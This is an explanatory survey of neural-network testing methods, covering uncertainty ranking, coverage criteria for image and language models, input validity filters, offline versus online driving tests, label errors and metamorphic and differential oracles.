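A classifier usually gives each class a probability. If it gives "car" 0.98 and the other two classes 0.01 each for one input, its uncertainty is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. If it gives the three classes 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for a second input, its uncertainty is 0.60, so a tester should label the second input first. Calculating uncertainty this way takes almost no extra computation, because the model already produces the probabilities.

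Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning*, found that simple uncertainty scores were better than neuron coverage or surprise at ranking misclassified inputs near the top. This makes sense because uncertainty relates directly to whether the answer is right, while a newly activated neuron may have nothing to do with it.

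Testers can find many more errors by labelling the images with the least certain predictions than by labelling a random sample. Suppose a model misclassifies 200 of 10,000 unlabelled images and a tester can label 500. The tester would find about ten of the errors in a random sample. If half of the errors are among the 500 images with the least certain predictions, the tester would find 100 by labelling those instead.

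But this method ranks the model's confident errors last, and these can be the most dangerous. If a driving system classifies a white trailer as bright sky with high confidence, the image will get a low uncertainty score and the system may not slow down. In principle, coverage could flag such an image if the image activated unusual neurons. The average ranking of errors can't show whether it would, because it doesn't separate confident errors from others.

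### Language models

These older experiments used image models, most of them small. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria on transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Their models ranged from BERT, which Google released in 2018, to a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, all old by 2026 standards. The tasks included sorting news stories, judging whether a review is positive, translating and summarising.

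The experiment used 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, and two altered copies of each. One copy had a change that left the model's answer the same, such as "How" misspelt as "Htow". The other had a change that made the model err, such as "medicine" misspelt as "medicwne". If coverage responds to errors, the second kind of copy should add more coverage than the first.

Erroneous texts raised coverage only slightly more than harmless misspellings did. Ren and colleagues give the average extra gain as 0.32 percentage points in their summary and 0.28 in their detailed results, and the averages in their table work out at about 0.23. By any of these figures, harmless misspellings would have added nearly all the coverage that erroneous texts did. On encoder-only models such as BERT, for example, harmless misspellings raised boundary coverage by 19.3 points and erroneous texts raised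 it by 19.8.

The effect was larger than average in models that generate text one word at a time. At a threshold of 0.75, erroneous texts raised neuron coverage in these models by 4.1 points, while harmless changes raised it by 1.9. At lower thresholds, some models had almost no neurons left to activate, so neither kind of text could add much coverage. A well-chosen threshold may therefore reveal a difference that is lost in the average. But a tester who saw coverage rise would not know whether an error had caused it.

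Ren and colleagues then tested coverage as a guide for fuzzing. They generated 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. They counted how many of the altered texts changed a classifier's answer.

| What guided the search | Failures in 10,000 texts | Gain over random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 1,589 | |
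| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 points |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 2.26 points |
| Boundary coverage, upper targets only | 1,801 | 2.12 points |
| All three criteria | 2,045 | 4.56 points |

The abstract and results table support a largest gain of 4.56 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives 3.35 per cent. Ren and colleagues call the gain slight, but the combined search found 29 per cent more failures than random changes did. Plain neuron coverage found only 15 more than random changes, a difference that chance could easily produce.

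The gain from all three criteria is probably too large to be chance, but coverage may not be the cause. When an altered text raised coverage, the guided search put it back in the pool to be altered again, while the random version altered only the original texts. Some texts in the guided search were therefore altered several times, and a heavily altered text is more likely to change the model's answer. It is also more likely to have a different meaning, in which case the new answer could be correct. Researchers could separate the effect of coverage from that of repeated alteration by returning the same number of texts to the pool but choosing them at random.

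Both searches produced 10,000 texts, but calculating the three criteria took about 265 seconds. At the rate it found failures, the random search would have needed roughly 2,870 more texts to find as many. Ren and colleagues don't report how long the random search took, so we can't tell which search would find more failures in the same computing time.

For translation and summarising, the researchers measured how far the altered inputs lowered BLEU, a score for how closely a model's text matches a reference text. They did not count individual failures. Random changes lowered BLEU by 7.1 per cent and the combined search lowered it by 10.7 per cent, but calculating coverage now took more than two hours.

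Coverage did much better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 real texts with two collections of slightly altered copies of a small subset, one equally large and one larger. They expected the real texts to score highest and the smaller collection of copies to score lowest. The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 combinations of model, criterion and setting on classification tasks, and in 44 of 55 when they included translation and summarising. Boundary coverage gave the expected order every time.

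Ren and colleagues also compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 divided equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 combinations. This comparison tests whether coverage is lower when a whole class is missing, though they describe it as a test of balance between classes. They didn't try a badly unbalanced suite containing both classes, such as 4,900 texts from one and 100 from the other.

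### How well the criticisms hold up

Kim and colleagues argue that research on coverage has relied too heavily on adversarial examples. Developers also regard mistakes in the training code and badly chosen settings as faults, and a model can misclassify an ordinary input that no attack would generate. Kim and colleagues think handling ordinary and borderline inputs is at least as important as resisting deliberate manipulation.

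This objection weakens the results from Harel-Canada and colleagues and from Ren and colleagues, who counted only artificially altered inputs, but it also weakens much of the evidence in favour of coverage. *DeepGauge*, for example, supported its criteria by showing that coverage rose when testers added adversarial examples. Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that earlier studies found a positive correlation between coverage and errors when the test sets contained adversarial examples, but no significant correlation when the inputs were natural. Their own experiment used only natural errors, so the objection doesn't apply to it, and it is the strongest evidence here that coverage is a poor guide to ordinary mistakes.

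Another reply is Kim and colleagues' point, from the NLC dispute, that a suite full of failures need not have high coverage. This undermines any experiment that relies on coverage jumping when failures are added to a suite. The comparison of harmful and harmless misspellings is such an experiment, although it does control for the number of texts and the kind of change.

The reply is weaker against experiments that raise coverage and then count failures, as Harel-Canada and colleagues did with attacks and Ren and colleagues with fuzzing. Kim and colleagues themselves recommend testing a criterion by using it to guide a test generator. The reply also weakens the case for treating coverage as evidence of safety, because a certifier learns little from the percentage if a suite can find many failures with low coverage and few with high coverage.

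Defenders can also say that coverage was always meant to make tests varied, and that it can do this even if it correlates only weakly with failures. The language model results support this, but Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and diversity in sets of natural images. The two findings may be compatible, because Ren and colleagues compared real texts with thousands of near-copies, which differ far more in variety than random sets of natural images do. Coverage may help a tester spot a suite that consists mostly of duplicates without helping them pick the more varied of two reasonable suites.

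Ren and colleagues also assumed that noisy copies are less diverse than real examples, which Kim and colleagues dispute. The assumption is still sensible for anyone looking for rare situations.

A developer who only wants variety may not need coverage. Geometric diversity was more closely related to faults on images than coverage was, and it works without access to the model. Coverage could still be worth calculating if it found failures that diversity and uncertainty both missed, such as the confident mistakes that an uncertainty ranking leaves until last. The experiments described here didn't test whether it does.

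None of these experiments measured rare, consequential failures in a deployed system either. They weighted all failures equally, so misreading a digit counted as much as steering the wrong way. Their test suites were also too small to contain many situations as rare as the one-in-100,000 case discussed earlier, and making small pixel changes or adding misspellings to other inputs would not make up for that.

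## Whether the failures found could occur in use

A picture that makes a network fail may reveal a serious danger or nothing of interest. To tell which, a tester needs to know whether the picture is a valid input, one that people can recognise and label. The tester also needs to know how likely such an input is in use and whether the network's error would harm anyone.

If a network recognises road signs, a tool that only counts its failures gives the same weight to failures on grey static, a stop sign painted bright green and a stop sign half covered in snow. The static isn't a valid input, because it shows no sign. The green sign is valid, since people can still read it, but most cars will never pass one. The snow-covered sign is valid and, in some places, common, but misreading it does no harm if the car stops anyway because its map shows the junction.

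### How a search drifts away from real inputs

Ordinary software often checks its inputs before using them. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a square-root function, which should report an error if it receives a negative number. A network that classifies animals has no such check, so it will name an animal even if the picture shows a car. It will also process an image of static, and any neurons the static activates count towards coverage.

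Nearly all possible images are meaningless. Each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST picture can take 256 shades, which allows about 10^1,888 pictures, and only a tiny share of them look like digits. When a search starts from a real digit, each change it makes to activate another neuron can produce a picture that no longer looks like a digit.

Coverage criteria can encourage unrealistic inputs. For example, if all of a neuron's weights are positive, its output is highest for a completely white image, so a search to raise that output will brighten the image until nothing is visible. Random noise can also increase boundary coverage by pushing neurons' outputs outside their training range. These effects may help explain why Harel-Canada and colleagues found that higher coverage often went with less natural images.

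As models improve, the images that make them fail may be more likely to be invalid. Riccio and Tonella report that, in their earlier work, images that caused errors were more often invalid when the model under test was good than when it was poor. This makes sense because a good model handles most recognisable images correctly, so a search has to move further away from them to make it fail.

### What people made of the generated images

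Riccio and Tonella tested five generators by asking people to judge the images they produced. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of existing images and favor changes that increase neuron coverage. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative model, a network that learns to produce new images resembling its training data. DeepJanus turns a digit into a set of curves, bends them and redraws the digit.

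The researchers used MNIST digits, photographs of house numbers from a dataset called SVHN, and ImageNet photographs. Each tool produced 100 images for each of the two digit tasks and 20 for ImageNet, except that DeepJanus had no suitable way to represent ImageNet photographs. Every image was meant to show a 5 or a pizza, and the network under test had misclassified all of them. (The researchers adapted DeepXplore to look for one model's errors instead of disagreements.)

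The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Two people looked at each image and either chose a class or marked the image invalid, meaning that it didn't belong to the task. The researchers discarded images when the two disagreed about validity. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of the remaining images that people judged valid, and the second is the share of valid images that still showed the original class.

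| Tool | MNIST digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

In the combined published counts, people judged 95 of 914 images invalid, or about 10 per cent. This excludes another 166 images on which the two people disagreed. If we count those as doubtful, about 24 per cent of all the images were invalid or doubtful.

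DeepXplore did worse than DLFuzz on all three datasets. Its lighting rule turned some digits almost completely white or black, while DLFuzz made much fainter changes. Riccio and Tonella suggest limiting the total distance between an altered image and its seed, since many small steps can add up to a large change.

A valid image can still be a false alarm. Sinvad produced convincing house numbers, but only 9 per cent of the valid ones still looked like a 5. People read one of them as a 1, and if the network also classified it as a 1, the tool would have recorded a correct answer as a failure. The ImageNet results are less certain, because each tool produced only 20 images and a single image changes a percentage by at least five points.

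### Rejecting inputs unlike the training data

Checking every image by hand takes a lot of work, which these tools are supposed to save. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) instead trained a variational autoencoder on the same images as the network under test. This generative model has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that tries to rebuild the image from them. A model trained only on digits usually rebuilds digits well and other pictures badly.

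The filter scores each test image by how probable it is under the decoder's reconstruction and rejects images that score below a threshold. To set the threshold for MNIST, the researchers scored real digits and pictures of clothing, then chose the value that best separated the two.

They applied the filter to tests that DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic had generated for eight networks. The filter rejected 42 per cent of the tests on average, including every test from DeepConcolic. On MNIST, it rejected more than 90 per cent of the images in which DeepXplore had altered one rectangle, but less than 1 per cent of those with many small dark patches.

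In 72 per cent of the comparisons, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid tests did. On the smallest MNIST network, DeepXplore's first 100 valid tests covered 69.2 per cent of the neurons and its first 100 invalid tests covered 67.3 per cent. Together they covered 80.8 per cent. Dola and colleagues describe the increase as artificial. Some of it may come from running 200 tests instead of 100, but a tester looking only at coverage would have had no reason to discard the invalid tests.

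The researchers then added the filter's score to DeepXplore's objective:

new objective(x) = DeepXplore's objective(x) + λ · p(x)

where p(x) is the probability score for image x and λ sets its weight. The search now tries to make the models disagree while keeping the image close to the training data. From 200 seeds on the smallest MNIST network, the number of valid tests rose from 1 to 29. Across all the networks, the average time needed to produce a valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

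But "valid" here means that an image passed the same filter that had guided the search. Riccio and Tonella compared this filter and a similar one, SelfOracle, with people's judgements. The two filters agreed with people 78 per cent of the time on average, but did very badly on DeepXplore's digits. People accepted 75 of those images and rejected 18. The filter from Dola and colleagues rejected 65 of the 75 images that people had accepted, and accepted all 18 that they had rejected.

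Riccio and Tonella attribute the wrong rejections to faint noise in the background. Real MNIST images have a plain black background, so the filter treats even slight noise there as unusual, while people ignore it. The wrong acceptances may have occurred because a nearly blank image is easy to rebuild. On ImageNet, both filters accepted every image, including six that people had rejected, apparently because they could rebuild almost any picture after training on such a varied collection.

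The results also depend on the choice of generative model. When Dola and colleagues repeated their test with PixelCNN++, it rejected every MNIST image from DLFuzz, whereas the first model had rejected fewer than half. In Riccio and Tonella's study, people accepted all of the DLFuzz digits on which they agreed. The 42 per cent figure therefore can't be taken as the share of tests that people would find meaningless.

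### Counting combinations of features

Testers can also use a generative model to measure variety among the inputs that pass a filter. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) does this with latent features, the short list of numbers that the model's encoder produces for each image. Some of these features correspond to properties that people can name, such as an object's size or position.

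The method divides the range of each feature into intervals and counts how many intervals, or combinations of them, the tests have reached. It ignores features that hardly vary between images. Unlike neuron coverage, it doesn't examine the network under test.

One example uses simple black-and-white shapes. The encoder finds five useful features, which roughly match horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. Each has four intervals, so there are 20 targets. The filter rejects one of the four test images, which is completely black. The other three reach 11 targets, so coverage is 55 per cent. Two more images, chosen to fill the gaps, reach the remaining nine.

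A stricter version counts pairs, such as "large" together with "far left". Five features form ten pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, so there are up to 160 targets. This comes closer to the clown example, which needs a test that combines a nose with the colour red. It works only if the generative model has learned separate features for the two properties, and Dola and colleagues note that latent features needn't match anything a person would recognise.

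Coverage can also be measured over the features that an encoder learns from the training data. Test suites with higher coverage of this kind reportedly tended to contain more inputs that exposed faults. This is encouraging, but the measure depends on what the training data contain. If they contain no snow, the encoder is unlikely to learn a feature for it, and a tester could reach full coverage without testing the network in snow.

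### What a filter throws away

A filter that removes nonsense can also remove the inputs that a tester most needs. Dola and colleagues' first filter wrongly rejected 0.3 per cent of real MNIST test images and 2.4 per cent of real house numbers, or about 625 of the 26,032 images in the house-number test set. These error rates are low for a filter, but if a dangerous situation makes up one input in 100,000, a filter that rejects 0.3 per cent of real inputs could reject every example of it.

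Input distribution coverage makes the trade-off explicit because the tester chooses a target density, the share of the generative model's distribution that the tests have to cover. The researchers suggest that 0.95 might suit an unimportant system and 0.99999 a critical one. They chose 0.9999 for their example with shapes, which leaves out one input in 10,000. A situation that occurs in one input in 100,000 could therefore lie entirely outside the region that counts towards coverage.

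Rejecting unusual inputs during testing would be easier to justify if the deployed system rejected them too. In their 2021 paper, Dola and colleagues sketch a system that filters inputs before they reach the network and sends any that fail to separate error-handling code. Testers could then leave those inputs out when testing the network, but they would have to test the filter on a wider range of inputs. The error handling also has to be safe. A car on a motorway can't wait for a more typical input, unlike a website that can ask for another photograph.

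Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, deliberately look for unlikely inputs. They generate images from chosen regions of a generative model's distribution and count how often two networks disagree about them. The table compares the most common 99 per cent of the distribution with a rare band that contains about one input in 10,000.

| Task | Disagreement on common inputs | Disagreement on rare inputs |
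|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Clothing | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Position on an airport runway | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Steering a simulated car | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The networks disagreed more often on rare inputs in four of the five tasks, and nearly four times as often on MNIST, which is a good reason not to discard all unlikely inputs. However, the steering networks did not disagree more often on them, so a tester can't assume that rarer inputs always expose more errors.

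Some of the disagreements may come from the generator. The two MNIST networks were 99.05 and 98.53 per cent accurate on real test images. Whenever they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so they could disagree on at most 0.95 + 1.47 = 2.42 per cent of those images. They disagreed on more than twice that share of the generated "common" images. The method deliberately tests unusual combinations of features, which could explain the difference, but some images may also be too ambiguous to have a correct answer. Dola and colleagues checked how realistic the common images were but did not check the rare band in the same way. They expect that going too far from the centre of the distribution will produce images that no longer resemble the training data.

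Rare inputs can have a higher failure rate than common ones and still account for few failures. If the MNIST percentages applied in use, common inputs would cause about 2,700 disagreements for every one from the rare band. Testing that band is therefore worthwhile mainly if its failures do far more harm than those on common inputs.

Even that calculation is valid only if inputs in use resemble the training data. A company that trains a driving model in California and deploys it in Sweden will encounter much more snow than its generative model predicts. Attackers can also change how often an input occurs. Riccio and Tonella consider tiny pixel changes more relevant to security testing than to ordinary testing, because such changes seldom arise naturally. But an attacker trying to get a malicious file past a detector can submit the same rare input as often as they like.

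Filtering can still make testing more useful if it removes enough nonsensical inputs. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) concludes that testing methods that model the data distribution can find more meaningful faults and help developers repair them, but can't guarantee safety. The paper also describes a method that separately checks an image's features and the visual quality of its pixels. This could help catch images that make no sense as a whole even though their details all look normal.

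### From a wrong output to a crash

Whether an error does harm depends on how the rest of the system responds to it. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of testing a driving model. In offline testing, the model receives a fixed set of images, and the tester compares each of the model's steering angles with the correct one. In online testing, the model controls a vehicle, usually in a simulator, so each steering angle affects the next camera image.

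An example shows why the results can differ. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its model chooses a direction ten times a second, so the car moves 2 metres between decisions. The car starts in the middle of its lane with 0.9 metres to spare on each side. For simplicity, assume the car moves exactly in the direction the model chooses.

In one test, the model's steering is wrong by 10 degrees on a single image. The car moves sideways by 2 × sin 10° ≈ 0.35 metres and stays in its lane. The next images show the car off centre, and the model steers it back. An offline test would record a large error, although nothing dangerous happened.

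In another test, the model steers 1 degree too far left on every image. Each decision moves the car 2 × sin 1° ≈ 0.035 metres to the left. After 26 decisions, or 2.6 seconds, the car has drifted 0.91 metres and is out of its lane. If the tester counts only errors above 5 degrees as failures, the model passes on all 26 images.

Averaging the errors wouldn't solve this. If the errors alternated between 1 degree left and 1 degree right, their average size would be the same, but the car would stay within about 4 centimetres of the centre. An offline test that doesn't account for the order and direction of the errors can't distinguish this harmless wobble from the drift that takes the car out of its lane.

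Online tests also produce inputs that a fixed dataset may lack. A careful human driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings contain few views from the edge. A model that drifts will receive those views and may make larger errors on them. Whether an input occurs in use therefore depends partly on the model's earlier outputs.

Ul Haq and colleagues compared offline and online testing of networks that steer simulated cars. Offline testing missed many of the safety violations that online testing found, but every large prediction error it did find led to a severe violation online. The researchers had hoped to use offline results to run fewer online tests, but they couldn't identify situations in which offline testing was accurate enough to replace online testing.

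The second result is more favorable to image-based tools than the 10-degree example. It suggests that testers shouldn't dismiss a large error just because it came from a single image. But the result comes from particular networks and simulated roads, and may not hold for altered still images such as DeepXplore's darkened guardrail scene.

Online testing can also be unrealistic. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier study by the same group, explains that most researchers use simulators because tests in real vehicles are expensive, slow and sometimes dangerous. A simulated road may lack details that affect the model, and a simulated car may not respond to steering or braking as a real car would.

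*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a small physical car with a virtual copy of it. Some failures occurred in both, but important differences remained even though the copy was faithful. Testing only in the simulator could therefore miss failures of the physical car or predict failures it wouldn't have.

The same three researchers later repeated the comparison between offline and online testing in *Model vs System Level Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, with results more favourable to offline testing. Errors on single images matched failures of the whole system, both simulated and physical, when the researchers looked at the stretch of road just before a failure and used similar-looking images with accurate labels. These conditions are hard to meet for a tester who doesn't yet know where the car will fail. Still, the results suggest that some of the earlier mismatch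 came from testing the model on the wrong images, and that offline tests may be useful for studying a known failure.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Waymo's robotaxis after one in Atlanta passed a school bus that had stopped to let children off. According to the agency, the car first stopped beside the bus, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm.

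That December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over the fault. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. The district said five of them happened after Waymo updated the software to fix the problem. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

These inputs were valid and occurred in use. They were not especially rare, given the number of cases in one school district within a few months. Passing a stopped school bus can kill a child, so the possible harm was severe even when nobody was hit.

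To expose the fault, a coverage-guided search would have had to produce a scene in which a bus was stopped and the car drove on. The test would also have had to check more than the car's first response, because in Atlanta the car behaved correctly at first. Differential testing would have needed another driving system that stayed stopped in the same scene, because two systems that both drove on would have agreed. Without such a system, the tester would have needed a rule that a car must wait until the bus withdraws its stop arm.

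## How a test decides that an output is wrong

Even when an input is realistic, like the snow-covered stop sign, a tester still has to decide whether the network has labelled it correctly as "stop", "give way" or "speed limit". Testers have three main kinds of oracle, or ways of checking the answer. One is the metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when someone alters the input in a known way.

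| Oracle | What goes in | What counts as an alarm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | The photograph and a person's answer | The network's answer differs from the person's | Someone's time for every photograph |
| Metamorphic relation | The photograph, an altered copy and a rule | The network's two answers break the rule | Writing the rule, then at least two runs per photograph |
| Disagreement | The photograph and a second network | The two networks answer differently | Building or obtaining a second good network |

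### Human labels

A label records what the sign says, which is what the tester needs to know, while the other two oracles only compare outputs. But labels exist only for inputs that someone has collected, and careful labelling is slow. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, against 5 seconds for workers on Mechanical Turk. If a dangerous situation appears in one image in 100,000, labelling random images at the experts' pace would take about 1,860 hours, or roughly a working year, for each example found.

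Experts also disagree with each other. At least two experts reviewed each of 1,934 ImageNet images, and they agreed on only 77 per cent and had to settle the rest together. People also make plain mistakes. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote simple questions for testing AI models and had four people answer each one without tools. Of the 1,260 answers, 248 were wrong, and a reviewer attributed 244 of those to the person rather than the question.

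Northcutt and colleagues searched for wrong labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. A program flagged examples whose labels fitted poorly with a trained model's predictions, and five Mechanical Turk workers judged each flagged example, or each of a sample in the largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15 per cent for MNIST, 0.54 per cent for CIFAR-10, 5.8 per cent for ImageNet and 10.1 per cent for QuickDraw, a collection of drawings.

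These are minimum figures, because the workers saw only flagged examples. The experts also checked ImageNet images that the program had not flagged and found problems with 16 per cent of them, which would bring the total for ImageNet close to 20 per cent. However, in more than half of those problem images, the original label and the program's alternative both applied. Excluding such images, the experts' figures imply that about 9 per cent of ImageNet's labels were wrong.

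*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar figure. Seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers normally use for testing. About 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, and 3.8 per cent of the images showed nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, a different snake that looks almost the same to a non-expert. The team confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Other rare inputs may need similar research, which takes longer than five seconds.

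A wrong label can make a test report a false failure or miss a real one. Suppose someone labels the snowy stop sign "give way". If the network correctly answers "stop", the test records a failure. If it also answers "give way", the test records the wrong answer as correct.

When a model is accurate, wrong labels can make a test report more false failures than real ones. If 1 per cent of 100,000 labels are wrong and the model independently errs on 0.1 per cent of the inputs, the test would report nearly 1,000 false failures and about 100 real ones. Only about one in eleven reported failures would be real.

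Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet using the new labels. All 66 classifiers in one group got the same 1,892 images "wrong". Among those with a clear verdict from the annotators, 61 per cent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 per cent of all images. Only 11 per cent were the hard cases a tester would want, correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the classifiers recognised. A tester who collects the images that every model fails will therefore get mostly mislabelled images.

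Kelly and colleagues had a similar problem. They kept only questions that had made at least one model fail, and grouped them into families of closely related versions. People could solve the main question in 251 of these families, but an audit then removed 115 of the 251 for ambiguity, wrong reference answers and other faults.

Wrong test labels are more likely to hide a model's failures when the model was trained on labels with the same mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 classifiers on the ImageNet images whose labels people had corrected. NASNet, a large network, came first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. This suggests that the larger network had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes. The comparison probably favours ResNet-18, though, because the predictions of a related network, ResNet-50,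 determined which images people reviewed.

Programs that search for wrong labels can miss most of them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports an audit of a collection of scanned pages from litigation, in which reviewers found a wrong or uncertain label on 11.8 per cent of the test pages. The method that Northcutt and colleagues had used found only 10.5 to 22.8 per cent of the wrong labels, because the model had learned the same errors and predicted them with high confidence. The human review took seven people about two years.

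A label can also be missing. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports 1,819 missing boxes and only 23 with the wrong class in the validation images of Pascal VOC, a dataset in which people drew boxes around objects. Many of the missing boxes were for small objects. If nobody drew a box around a distant pedestrian, the test counts a correct detection of that pedestrian as a false alarm and doesn't penalize a detector for missing them.

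### Metamorphic relations

A tester can use a metamorphic relation to check a network's answers on inputs that nobody has labelled. For example, slightly brightening the photograph of the snowy sign should not change the network's answer, whatever the sign is.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied this idea to three networks from the Udacity steering competition. Their tool alters road photographs by adding rain, fog or blur, for example, and then checks the steering angle. The simplest relation requires exactly the same angle before and after the change. But Tian and colleagues note that there is usually no single correct angle, so this rule would raise many false alarms. They used a looser one:

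(labelled angle − angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × MSE

The labelled angle is the human label for the original image, MSE is the network's average squared error on the original images, and λ is the tolerance the tester chooses.

The tolerance can be large. The networks output steering angles on a scale where 1 means 25 degrees, the car's maximum. One network had an MSE of 0.06. If that figure uses the same scale, a λ of 5 allows a squared error of 0.3, which is an error of about 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees.

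The number of violations across the three networks depended heavily on λ:

| λ | Violations in fog | Violations in rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 |

In DeepTest, raising λ, which sets the tolerance, from 1 to 10 removed 99 per cent of the violations in rain, so a count of violations means little unless the tolerance is also given. At a λ of 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 violations across all types of change, 4,112 of them from one network in fog. The researchers looked through the images and judged 130 of the violations, about 2 per cent, to be false alarms. They were checking their own tool and describe the check as subjective and approximate.

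Some alterations change the correct answer. Rotating a road photograph by 30 degrees, for instance, may make the original steering angle wrong. For simple changes such as rotation and blur, Tian and colleagues therefore counted violations only if the network's average error on images altered that way stayed close to its error on the originals. This rule avoids false alarms, but it can also discard real failures. If a network steers badly on nearly every blurred image, its average error on those images rises, and the rule excludes the violations found with blur.

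A model that is wrong in the same way before and after the change passes the simplest relation. Suppose the road bends left and the correct angle is 10 degrees left, but the network steers 10 degrees right in both dry weather and rain. The two outputs are identical, so the test reports no error. DeepTest's looser rule would catch this error because the output is 20 degrees from the labelled angle. That rule requires someone to label the original image, but the same label can be used for many altered copies.

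*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) measured how often relations miss errors by running 36 of them on three now-old language models with labelled datasets. In one task, the model had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. According to the labels, the models answered the original question wrongly in about 29 per cent of these tests, and the relation flagged only about a fifth of those errors. A model that misunderstands a sentence will often misunderstand a paraphrase of it too, so comparing the two answers can fail to reveal the error.

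The relations also found errors that the labels could not. In 13 per cent of the tests on this task, the model's original answer was right but the relation still failed, which often means that the model got the altered version wrong. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand across all four tasks and judged 62 per cent to be real faults. False alarms came most often from faulty alterations, such as a paraphrase that changed the meaning.

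*LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool used in this experiment, reports false alarm rates from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the relation and the task. Each test needs only two or three runs of the model, so most of the effort goes into writing good relations. Marijan and Gotlieb call this work laborious for systems that accept a wide range of inputs.

Current models still give inconsistent answers to related questions. The final version of Kelly and colleagues' exam has 136 families of four similar questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, their average fell to 86 per cent.

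Much of that drop comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. The five models averaged about 96.9 per cent on a single try. If each model always gave the same answer to the same question, and its mistakes on the four versions were independent, it would get all four right only 0.969⁴ ≈ 88 per cent of the time.

The exam scores every answer against a reference, so it isn't strictly a metamorphic test, but its results suggest which comparisons would be useful. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any mistake had mistakes on only one of the four versions, so comparing versions would expose many errors if the tester knows how the answers should be related. Comparing repeated answers to the same question would expose fewer, because about half of the shortfall across all 18 models came from questions that a model got wrong on all six recorded tries.

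### Disagreement between models

Differential testing doesn't need a label or an altered copy. The table shows the possible outcomes when two networks classify the snowy stop sign and similar photographs. The example answers are for a photograph whose correct answer is "stop", and the counts are invented.

| Case | Network A | Network B | Alarm? | Photographs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Stop | Stop | No | 920 |
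| One wrong | Stop | Give way | Yes | 60 |
| Both wrong, differently | Speed limit | Give way | Yes | 8 |
| Both wrong, alike | Give way | Give way | No | 12 |

At least one network is wrong on 80 photographs, and the comparison flags 68 of them. It misses the 12 in the last row, where both networks give the same wrong answer. In a task with only two possible answers, such as "malicious" or "harmless", two wrong networks always agree, so the third row is empty and the comparison misses every joint error.

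When two networks disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one. If network A answers "stop" and network B answers "give way", either could be right, or the sign could be a speed limit and both could be wrong. A third network would allow a majority vote, but the majority can also be wrong, as it was for some of DeepXplore's automatic labels.

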